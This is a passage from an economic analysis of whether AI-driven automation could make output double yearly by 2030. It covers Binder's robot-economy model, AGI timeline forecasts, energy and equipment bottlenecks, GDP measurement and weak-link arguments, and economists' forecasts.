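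These times assume that a factory starts producing as soon as builders have its materials. Binder also calculated how long the first doubling would take with construction lags and limits on saving. The table gives the results in years, for plants running around the clock.

| Share of output saved | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
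| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

With a half-year lag and half of output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. This is a reasonable central case and matches Binder's summary of about four years followed by about two.

In the model, a country that now consumes four-fifths of its output can start saving half without people consuming less than they do today. The extra investment comes from the extra output of plants that run day and night. Saving more than about 70% of output brings no further benefit, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster.

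Tearing down unneeded buildings for their materials would save a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but people still use most of it, and houses are of little use for building factories.

Binder points out that his starting conditions could be wrong in either direction. Investors might take time to react, and early automated construction might be slow. But the economy will probably have shifted towards automation and capital goods before machines can do everything, which would shorten the transition.

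### How many robots the transition uses

At $30,000 per robot, Binder's emergency case passes 20 million robots around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Twenty million is far below the 80 to 117 million that earlier calculations gave for doubling US output. Those calculations spread extra labour across the whole economy, while Binder's robots mostly work in industry and have new machinery.

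Twenty million robots running all year at human speed would do the work of about 88 million people, roughly four times the 22 million or so Americans now employed in manufacturing, construction and mining.

Binder finds his result broadly consistent with Denain and Rivière's range of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year in 2030. But their range is for the whole world, while his model covers only the United States, which makes almost no humanoids today. The model also treats a robot as $30,000 worth of metal, motors and electronics from existing suppliers, with no separate robot industry that must first build factories and find reducers. For the United States to get 20 million robots in four years, production would therefore have to grow faster than Denain and Rivière consider plausible, unless the country could buy most of the world's output.

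### Putting dates on the doublings

The next table counts forward from three possible dates for full automation. The fast case has no construction lags and no limit on saving. The central case has a half-year lag and half of output saved. In both cases, plants run around the clock.

| Full automation begins | Case | Energy doubles | Energy reaches 4 times | Energy reaches 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
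| 1 January 2027 | Fast | May 2029 | October 2030 | November 2031 |
| 1 January 2027 | Central | April 2031 | August 2033 | – |
| 1 January 2028 | Fast | May 2030 | October 2031 | November 2032 |
| 1 January 2028 | Central | April 2032 | August 2034 | – |
| 1 January 2030 | Fast | May 2032 | October 2033 | November 2034 |
| 1 January 2030 | Central | April 2034 | August 2036 | – |

In the fast case, energy output first doubles in about a year between the second and third dates. Full automation would have had to begin in early February 2026 for that doubling to finish by the end of 2030.

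A start in January 2027 would come close to 100% annual growth by 2030. Interpolating between Binder's dates suggests that energy output would grow by roughly 70% during 2030 in the fast case and 25% in the central case. But 1 January 2027 is less than three months away, and companies are still testing whether humanoids can do single factory tasks.

Binder estimates that an economy using 2017 production methods and reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, so the central case never reaches annual doubling with those methods. To double every year, the economy would have to save more or use the faster production methods he considers possible without human workers.

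### When could full automation begin?

Binder gives no start date. He wrote in August 2026 that current AI systems are not close to AGI, and that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

The AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes predictions of AI progress, has made some of the earliest forecasts. It predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts have since moved slightly earlier.

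One of its methods extrapolates from how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes engineers twice as fast at coding, and that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months. He thinks an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That would put the Automated Coder at about the middle of 2028.

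The starting figure is uncertain. Anthropic employees reported a fourfold speed-up in a survey, but a study by METR, which measures AI abilities, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks its result is too low, because engineers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. If the real speed-up were 1.1 times, the same calculation would give just over three years instead of 21 months.

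Brendan Halstead, another forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All of the group's latest forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown.

An Automated Coder would still be far from full automation. It would speed up AI research, which could lead to AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work, but someone would still have to do the physical work.

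Other forecasters expect general AI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 among AI experts, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, give 2047. These dates apply only if general AI arrives before 2100, which both groups consider 80% likely. The survey defines general AI as AI that outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so even these dates do not cover robots.

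These panels may be too cautious. In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters expected the best AI to complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success by the end of the year. METR reported a result of 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still running.

One Metaculus question includes robotic skills in its definition of general AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, forecasters gave a 25% chance of such AI by 2029 and 50% by 2033 as of February 2026. By late July, the median forecast was October 2032. If full automation began then, energy output would first double in early 2035 in the fast case and early 2037 in the central one. Forecasters disagree widely, however. In an August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2027 to December 2041.

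### Why physical work may come later

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought expect machines to take over physical work after cognitive work. Office work produces far more training data and avoids many of the practical problems of the physical world.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms do so in a year or less. Once a company has trained a better AI model, it can run millions of copies almost immediately, but building millions of robots would take years.

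Binder thinks the gap could be short because robot bodies are already good enough for many jobs. People have used remote-controlled arms to build structures underwater and, since the late 1940s, to handle radioactive material. Amputees have farmed and welded with a prosthetic hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work with such simple equipment, a sufficiently capable AI should be able to as well.

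These examples are good evidence that robots don't need perfect hands, but weaker evidence about speed and cost, because operators generally used remote-controlled arms in places too dangerous for people, where slow work was acceptable. Even a one- or two-year delay between cognitive and physical automation would move a 2028 start to 2029 or 2030.

### Could power supply double that fast?

The United States generates about 4,400 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. Doubling that in 4.3 years would mean adding about 1,000 TWh a year, almost as much as the world added in 2024. US generation rose by only about 100 TWh that year. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, notes that demand from data centres and new industry has ended two decades of flat electricity use.

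China doubled its electricity output in five years, from about 1,650 TWh in 2002 to 3,280 TWh in 2007, mostly by building coal plants. That is only slightly slower than Binder's central case, and China did it with human workers. But the United States would have to add three times as much electricity each year as China did.

Existing power stations could supply part of the increase. American gas plants have a capacity of about 500 gigawatts (GW) and produce a little over 40% of what they could if they always ran at full power. Raising that to 80% would add about 1,600 TWh a year, but pipelines would have to deliver nearly twice as much gas. Running factories overnight would help, because demand is low then and many power plants are idle.

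Supplying the other 2,800 TWh with new gas plants would take about 400 GW of turbines, or 93 GW a year. GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, had orders and reservations for about 80 GW at the end of 2025. It planned to raise production to around 20 GW a year in 2026, so a new customer would wait about four years.

Other equipment is also slow to arrive. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports waits of two to four years for large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. New power plants usually take several years to build, and high-voltage lines seven to ten years or more, whereas a large data centre takes only 18 to 24 months.

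Delays on that scale would change Binder's results considerably. In his model, raising the construction lag from half a year to a full year delays the first doubling by about a year and a half. If the pattern continued, the first doubling would take between eight and nine years with an average lag of two years.

But many of these delays have legal or commercial causes. At the end of 2024, US power projects totaling about 2,300 GW were waiting for permission to connect to the grid, more than the capacity of all existing US power plants. Developers will never build many of them, and an emergency law could speed up approval for the rest. Factories could also avoid long power lines by moving next to power stations.

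Equipment shortages are harder to remove, and Binder's model probably understates them. It has only 71 industries, so it groups transformers with household appliances, and gas turbines with air conditioners. The planner can therefore use a washing-machine factory's capacity to make transformers. A real washing-machine factory would need different machinery and staff to do this, and transformer makers would need more of a special steel that few mills produce.

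### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power avoids the wait for turbines. The world installed about 600 GW of panels in 2024, enough to produce roughly 700 TWh a year. If the United States had bought all of them and installed them in sunny places, they would have generated about 900 TWh a year, close to what the country would need each year in the central case.

The world could not double its electricity supply that way. It generates about 31,000 TWh a year, so doubling that in 4.3 years would require installing panels at an average of ten times the 2024 rate. Factories could make about twice as many panels as were installed that year, a fifth of what would be needed.

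Batteries are even further behind. Storing half a day of the extra electricity would take about 42 TWh of batteries. The world's factories could make about 3 TWh a year in 2024, so at that rate they would need about 14 years, even if they made no batteries for cars.

### What cheaper power would change

An economy's energy payback time, the time its power system takes to produce the energy used to build it, limits how fast the economy can grow. Binder calculates that with today's technology, an electrified US economy running on solar power would have a payback time of about 1.6 years for electricity. Its maximum growth rate would be 0.48, or 62% a year, before accounting for construction delays. With the present mix of fuels, the maximum is 1.15, or about 216% a year. Free energy would raise it only to about 1.5, or roughly 350% a year, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth.

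He then designed a solar power system that could be reproduced quickly rather than last a long time. Today's panels last about 25 years, but an economy that doubles every few months could replace its panels after one year. His panel is a thin plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel. Cheap batteries made from iron ore would store power for the night.

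With storage and 1,000 km of power lines, the system repays its energy in 10.4 days. The factories that make it also take energy to build, and faster growth leaves less time to spread that cost. If *g* is the growth rate per day, the limit is:

1 ÷ *g* = 10.4 + 154 × *g*

This gives a rate of 0.054 per day, so the system could double every 13 days, or every 16 days after allowing for the time to make materials and build factories. The shortest possible doubling time is between ten days and a month across four versions of the design, with transport delays of up to 12 days at each step.

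A system like this could remove energy as the main limit on later doublings, but could hardly help by 2030. Binder's design assumes decades of engineering progress. It uses perovskite solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. He designed it with help from Claude, and he thinks robots, vehicles or chips might limit growth once energy no longer does. At around 100 terawatts, several times the world's present energy use, the system would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium unless engineers changed the design or found new sources.

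### Directing people instead of robots

AI might raise physical production long before robots could replace workers. Davidson and Hadshar argue that AI could direct human workers well enough to increase physical output about tenfold, and a summary by Forethought puts this "within a few years". Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise each of them in real time while coordinating whole factories and construction projects.

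A tenfold rise would mean average growth of 115% a year if it took three years, or 58% if it took five. Because such a rise would require only cognitive AI, its possibility is the best argument for growth near Musk's figure by 2030.

Davidson and Hadshar multiply gains of 2x from more productive workers, 3x from better-run companies and 2x from additional manual workers to get 12x, which they round to about 10x. They call their work a rough research note and say they are uncertain about each factor.

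The first factor comes from studies of how much workers in the same job differ in output. In mostly manual jobs, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, about one in 740, produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. To double productivity, AI would have to bring everyone slightly above that level, but some of the difference comes from strength, dexterity and practice, which AI's advice cannot replace. On an assembly line, a faster worker also has to wait for the next part.

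The factor of 3 for better-run companies is the least convincing. Davidson and Hadshar cite studies in which companies two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. Many of those companies have better equipment or more valuable products as well as better managers. Binder allows a factor of only about 1.17 for better management. The first two factors also overlap, since part of running a company well is hiring and training good workers.

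The final factor depends on office workers moving to manual jobs once AI can do their work. If half of all workers already do physical work, moving everyone else would double the manual workforce. If two-thirds do, it would grow by only 50%.

Even if every factor is right, output would rise less than effective labour because workers also need machines. With the production function used earlier and the same amount of capital, four times as much effective labour raises output by a factor of 4^0.6, or 2.3. Multiplying by 3 for better-run companies gives 6.9, while using Binder's 1.17 instead gives 2.7. A 2.7-fold increase over five years would mean growth of 22% a year, which would be extraordinary but far below 100%.

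Materials and power would limit output further. Good management can reduce waste, but ten times as many cars still need nearly ten times as much steel, and better instructions cannot make a power station exceed its capacity. In Binder's fast case, energy output takes almost five years to reach eight times its present level, even with all the robots the economy can use.

Output per worker at wartime American aircraft factories rose 4.6-fold, which is some evidence that large gains are possible. But those factories started from small-batch production and received billions of dollars' worth of new plants and machine tools. Most modern factories already use mass production, so they have less to gain.

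AI-directed workers could still bring the transition forward. Without robots, Binder's emergency case would require people to staff every plant around the clock. That would take up to 90 million workers in US manufacturing, construction and mining, about four times as many as today. If AI took over most office work, many of those workers could come from offices, and the boom could begin before robots were ready. But if the boom began on 1 January 2028 and matched Binder's fast case, energy output would not be doubling about once a year until November 2032.

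## Would measured GDP double if robot output did?

Doubling robot output would barely change measured GDP, because robots are such a small part of the economy. As the goods that robots produce became cheaper, they would also count for less in GDP. For GDP to double, production would have to rise across most of the economy, or buyers would have to accept what robots make in place of whatever stayed scarce.

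### How prices weight growth

Each product's weight in real GDP growth is its share of spending:

GDP growth = sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Ten million humanoids at $30,000 each would be worth $300 billion, or about 0.25% of world GDP in 2025. At constant prices, doubling production to 20 million would add about 0.25% to it. The goods and services that robots produce count separately toward GDP.

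Suppose an economy produces $100 of output, $20 of it from one sector. If that sector starts making ten times as much and the rest of the economy doesn't change, then at the old prices the sector's output rises to $200 and total output to $280. But people rarely want ten times as much of something at the same price, so the price falls, and each extra unit adds less to GDP than the one before.

The size of the fall depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how readily buyers switch between the sector's goods and everything else. The elasticity is high between wooden and metal furniture but low between tyres and cars, because cheap tyres are of little use without more cars.

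| Elasticity of substitution | Sector's new price, relative to the rest | Sector's new share of spending | Total output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | unchanged | 71% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 32% of the old price | 44% | 2.05 |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 2.4% | 1.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1.10 |

The same tenfold increase more than doubles the economy if the goods substitute easily for each other, but adds only 10 to 22% if people need them together. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even infinite output from this sector would raise total output by only 25%.

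The table assumes that statisticians update prices continuously. US statisticians average the growth calculated at old prices with the growth calculated at new ones. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, that average would be 69% if the whole change fell between two price updates, and 25% if statisticians split the change into four equal steps. In an economy changing this fast, measured GDP could overstate the economy's size unless statisticians updated prices several times a year.

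Other measurement errors are probably too small to hide a doubling. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments for and against growth above 30% a year, considers the objection that GDP leaves out free products such as Wikipedia. It cites an estimate that counting free content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth from 1995 to 2014. Statistical agencies can be slow to include new products, but later revisions of US growth figures show no consistent bias.

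If every industry grows at the same rate, relative prices can stay the same and the weights given to each industry don't affect measured GDP growth. Binder's automated economy eventually grows this way, so its measured GDP would double along with its robot output. Before then, machinery output would grow much faster than housing or health care, and measured growth would depend on how far machinery prices fell.

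### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

In 1967, the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving ones grow. A hospital, for example, has to raise nurses' pay to compete with other employers, even if each nurse still cares for the same number of patients. Nursing therefore becomes more expensive compared with manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

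In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the idea to automation. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Machines eventually do nearly all the tasks, but growth stays steady, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income by doing the few that remain.

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. According to a chart in Jones's lecture slides, information technology has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% of US value added since 1985, because falling prices have offset the enormous growth in computing. Electrification, the car and the internet did not raise the long-run growth rate of US income per person.

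Jones calls the tasks that hold back production "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here *s* is those tasks' share of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which must be below one. Software is about 2% of US GDP. Infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

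They also simulate growth over time, including the automation of research. If AI progress follows past trends, growth in US income per person reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In their fastest scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Growth then reaches 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040. Modeled income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

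These simulations depend on past rates of automation, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic". In their main estimate for US private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true rate of automation was half the rate estimated with ChatGPT, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

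### The last tasks to automate

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that slow tasks limit total output, but argue that it could still become enormous. How large it gets depends heavily on what happens to the workers and equipment that automation frees. The table shows how many times larger output becomes if machines are infinitely productive at every task except the slow ones. It uses their formulas with an elasticity of one-third, which they consider pessimistic.

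| Tasks that machines cannot do | Freed workers and equipment stay idle | Freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 8 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 32 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 89 |

If all workers can move to the tasks that remain, automating the first 75% of tasks multiplies output by eight, and automating another 20% multiplies it by a further 11. Growth therefore accelerates towards the end, even if automation continues at a constant pace, because the last tasks limit total output.

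The right-hand column is a best case because it assumes that lawyers can become as good at rewiring houses as electricians, and that office computers can do the work of cement mixers. The left-hand column is too low, since at least some people would change jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledge that assuming infinite productivity exaggerates the gain. If AI added nine times the present amount of work to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

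The gains would also have to come quickly. An eightfold increase averages 100% a year if it takes three years, but only 23% if it takes ten.

The elasticity is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States, while Jones and Tonetti cite a newer estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. Neither directly measures substitution between tasks. When wages rise, companies can give more tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. This is a reason to take values below 0.45 seriously.

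Potlogea and Ho report that in an Epoch AI model with a default elasticity of about 0.6, growth passes 30% a year once machines do roughly 50 to 70% of tasks. But they consider the large accelerations the model produces within its first five years "far too aggressive to be plausible".

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly object to the pace of automation in their model. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that a single stock of ideas improves every task in the model, whereas real companies would have strong incentives to direct research at the bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of another version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, and attributes the gap to earlier automation.

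The two sides are closer than their forecasts suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes if machines eventually do every task. But they think a few tasks may always need people, in which case growth falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which they put at 0.5% a year. They think tasks such as comforting a patient with dementia and running a kindergarten class will probably need people for at least several decades. Erdil and Besiroglu, much like Binder, ask what happens after AI can do nearly all work.

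### Could software do it alone?

To estimate how much AI could add without robots, Jones and Tonetti assume that work a person could do remotely on a computer accounts for half of all pay, or a third of GDP. This is reasonable, since the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that jobs people could do entirely from home accounted for 46% of US wages, or about 28% of GDP if workers receive 60% of output.

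The next table shows how much output would rise if AI did an unlimited amount of this work. The middle column uses Jones and Tonetti's formula. The last column assumes that everyone who did the work moves to a physical job, which doubles the physical workforce, and that the stock of machinery and buildings stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if former office workers stay idle (start = 1) | Output if they take physical jobs (start = 1) |
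|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 4.7 |

If office workers stay idle, output can double only if the elasticity is above about 0.63, but 0.5 is enough if they all take physical jobs. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's work by the managing editor of the journal that published it, also reports a 19% gain, but for cognitive work that makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives that result with an elasticity of only 0.2.

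Unlimited cognitive work could therefore double output, but probably not in a year, because companies would have to reorganise and about half the workforce would need new skills. If the change took five years, a doubling would mean average growth of 15% a year, and even the 4.7-fold increase would mean 36%.

Software could not repeat the gain either, because once cognitive work is unlimited, more of it adds nothing. Further growth would have to come from better physical technology or more equipment. Jones thinks growth could eventually accelerate a great deal because AI researchers could design better machines. Without robots, though, people would still have to build those machines.

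### Land

AI can't create land, but the world has plenty for the first few doublings. Erdil and Besiroglu note that built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if built-up land had to grow in proportion to output, the economy could grow about 67-fold before using all the habitable land.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider growth of 30% a year, which would take 16 years to use that land. Growth of 100% a year would take six, and would displace farms and forests well before then. Well-located land is also much scarcer than land in general. People who want to live in central London cannot substitute a house in Siberia, so as other goods became cheap, people would spend a larger share of their money on rent, which would slow measured growth.

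### Permits and regulation

Governments could restrict the training of large AI models, require human supervision in hospitals and courts, or refuse permission for new factories. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent very fast growth this century, because countries that imposed them would give up enormous wealth and military power. They cite England, which tried to protect its industrial technology by banning skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting machinery. People smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s, and the government abandoned the bans by the 1840s.

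This history gives little support to the expectation of a doubling by 2030. Rules that delayed robots by three years would hardly matter over a century, but they would take up most of the time left before 2030.

Unreliable AI could have a similar effect without any new law. If companies could not trust AI to work unsupervised, people would still have to make important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu say this could plausibly block growth above 30% if people had to keep doing a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks was about one-third. They consider both values pessimistic.

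### Consumption and demand

Annual doubling may require less saving than in Binder's model. In a simpler model, Erdil and Besiroglu find that saving 20% of income is enough for growth of 30% a year if the computing needed to replace a worker costs $15,000. Annual doubling in that model, which leaves out the cost of robot bodies, would require saving roughly half of income. That would be very high, but not far above the 40% or so that some East Asian countries have saved.

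People may also prefer to get some services from other people. Chess fans still watch human champions, although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that 5 to 10% of today's tasks would lose their value if a machine did them. With their preferred elasticity of 0.7, output could still grow more than a thousandfold, but this again requires workers to move freely to the remaining tasks.

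It is less clear who would buy everything else. Most people get their spending money from jobs, which full automation could eliminate. Jones expects that governments would have to redistribute more income, and notes that there would be far more to share. Robot owners could also add to GDP by spending their profits on more robots, since GDP counts purchases of machinery as well as consumption, but they would do so only while they expected enough customers.

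People would probably want the extra goods if they had the money. World consumption, including public services, is now about $11,000 per person a year. Doubling it would still leave the average person far poorer than the average American today. After five doublings it would be about $350,000, and people would probably spend much of that on things robots could not easily multiply, such as well-located homes and human company.

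### What economists forecast

Most economic forecasts of AI's effects assume that human workers will still run physical production. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.7% over ten years. He estimated that AI could profitably take over tasks producing about 4.6% of output in that time, and multiplied that share by an average cost saving of about 14%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

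Wachter and Wachter (2026) base their estimates in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* on technology companies' spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $381 billion in 2025 and expect to invest about $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter calculate that AI-sector productivity would have to rise 2.7-fold for investment on the scale they project for 2027 to pay off. That increase alone would add 5 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030.

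They then allow for further jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance per year over two years. In the most extreme scenario, the extra growth by 2030 is 58 points in the paper's summary but about 40 in its introduction. Spread over four years, 58 points would add about 12% a year. The method shows what would justify the companies' spending, but the companies could be wrong. Telecommunications companies' investment reached about 1.5% of US GDP in the late 1990s, shortly before many of them failed.

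*The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a 2026 White House report, collects estimates that AI will raise GDP by anywhere from about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years. Even the highest would add less than 4 percentage points to annual growth. The White House argues that the lowest estimates already look implausible because AI investment added 1.3% to GDP at an annual rate in the first half of 2025. But the estimates are for GDP years from now, and an investment boom adds to GDP only while it lasts.

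| Forecast | Result | Do machines take over physical work? |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7% higher productivity after ten years | No |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points of extra productivity growth a year | No |
| Wachter and Wachter | 5 to 58 points of extra growth in total by 2030 | Not modelled separately |
| Studies of partial automation in the White House chapter | GDP about 1 to 45% higher, mostly after ten years | At most partly |
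| Jones and Tonetti, fastest scenario | Growth of 6.1% a year in 2030 | Gradually |
| Robin Hanson's 2001 model, as the White House reports it | Growth of 45% a year | Yes, along with all other work |

The median forecast of 2.5% a year in the survey of economists and AI company staff includes the automation of physical work only as far as respondents thought it likely.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that growth above 30% a year is about as likely as not this century, if AI that can do nearly all human work arrives. They give no probability for 2030. Hanson's 45% annual growth rate is for an economy in which machines already do every human task, and that economy would take almost two years to double.
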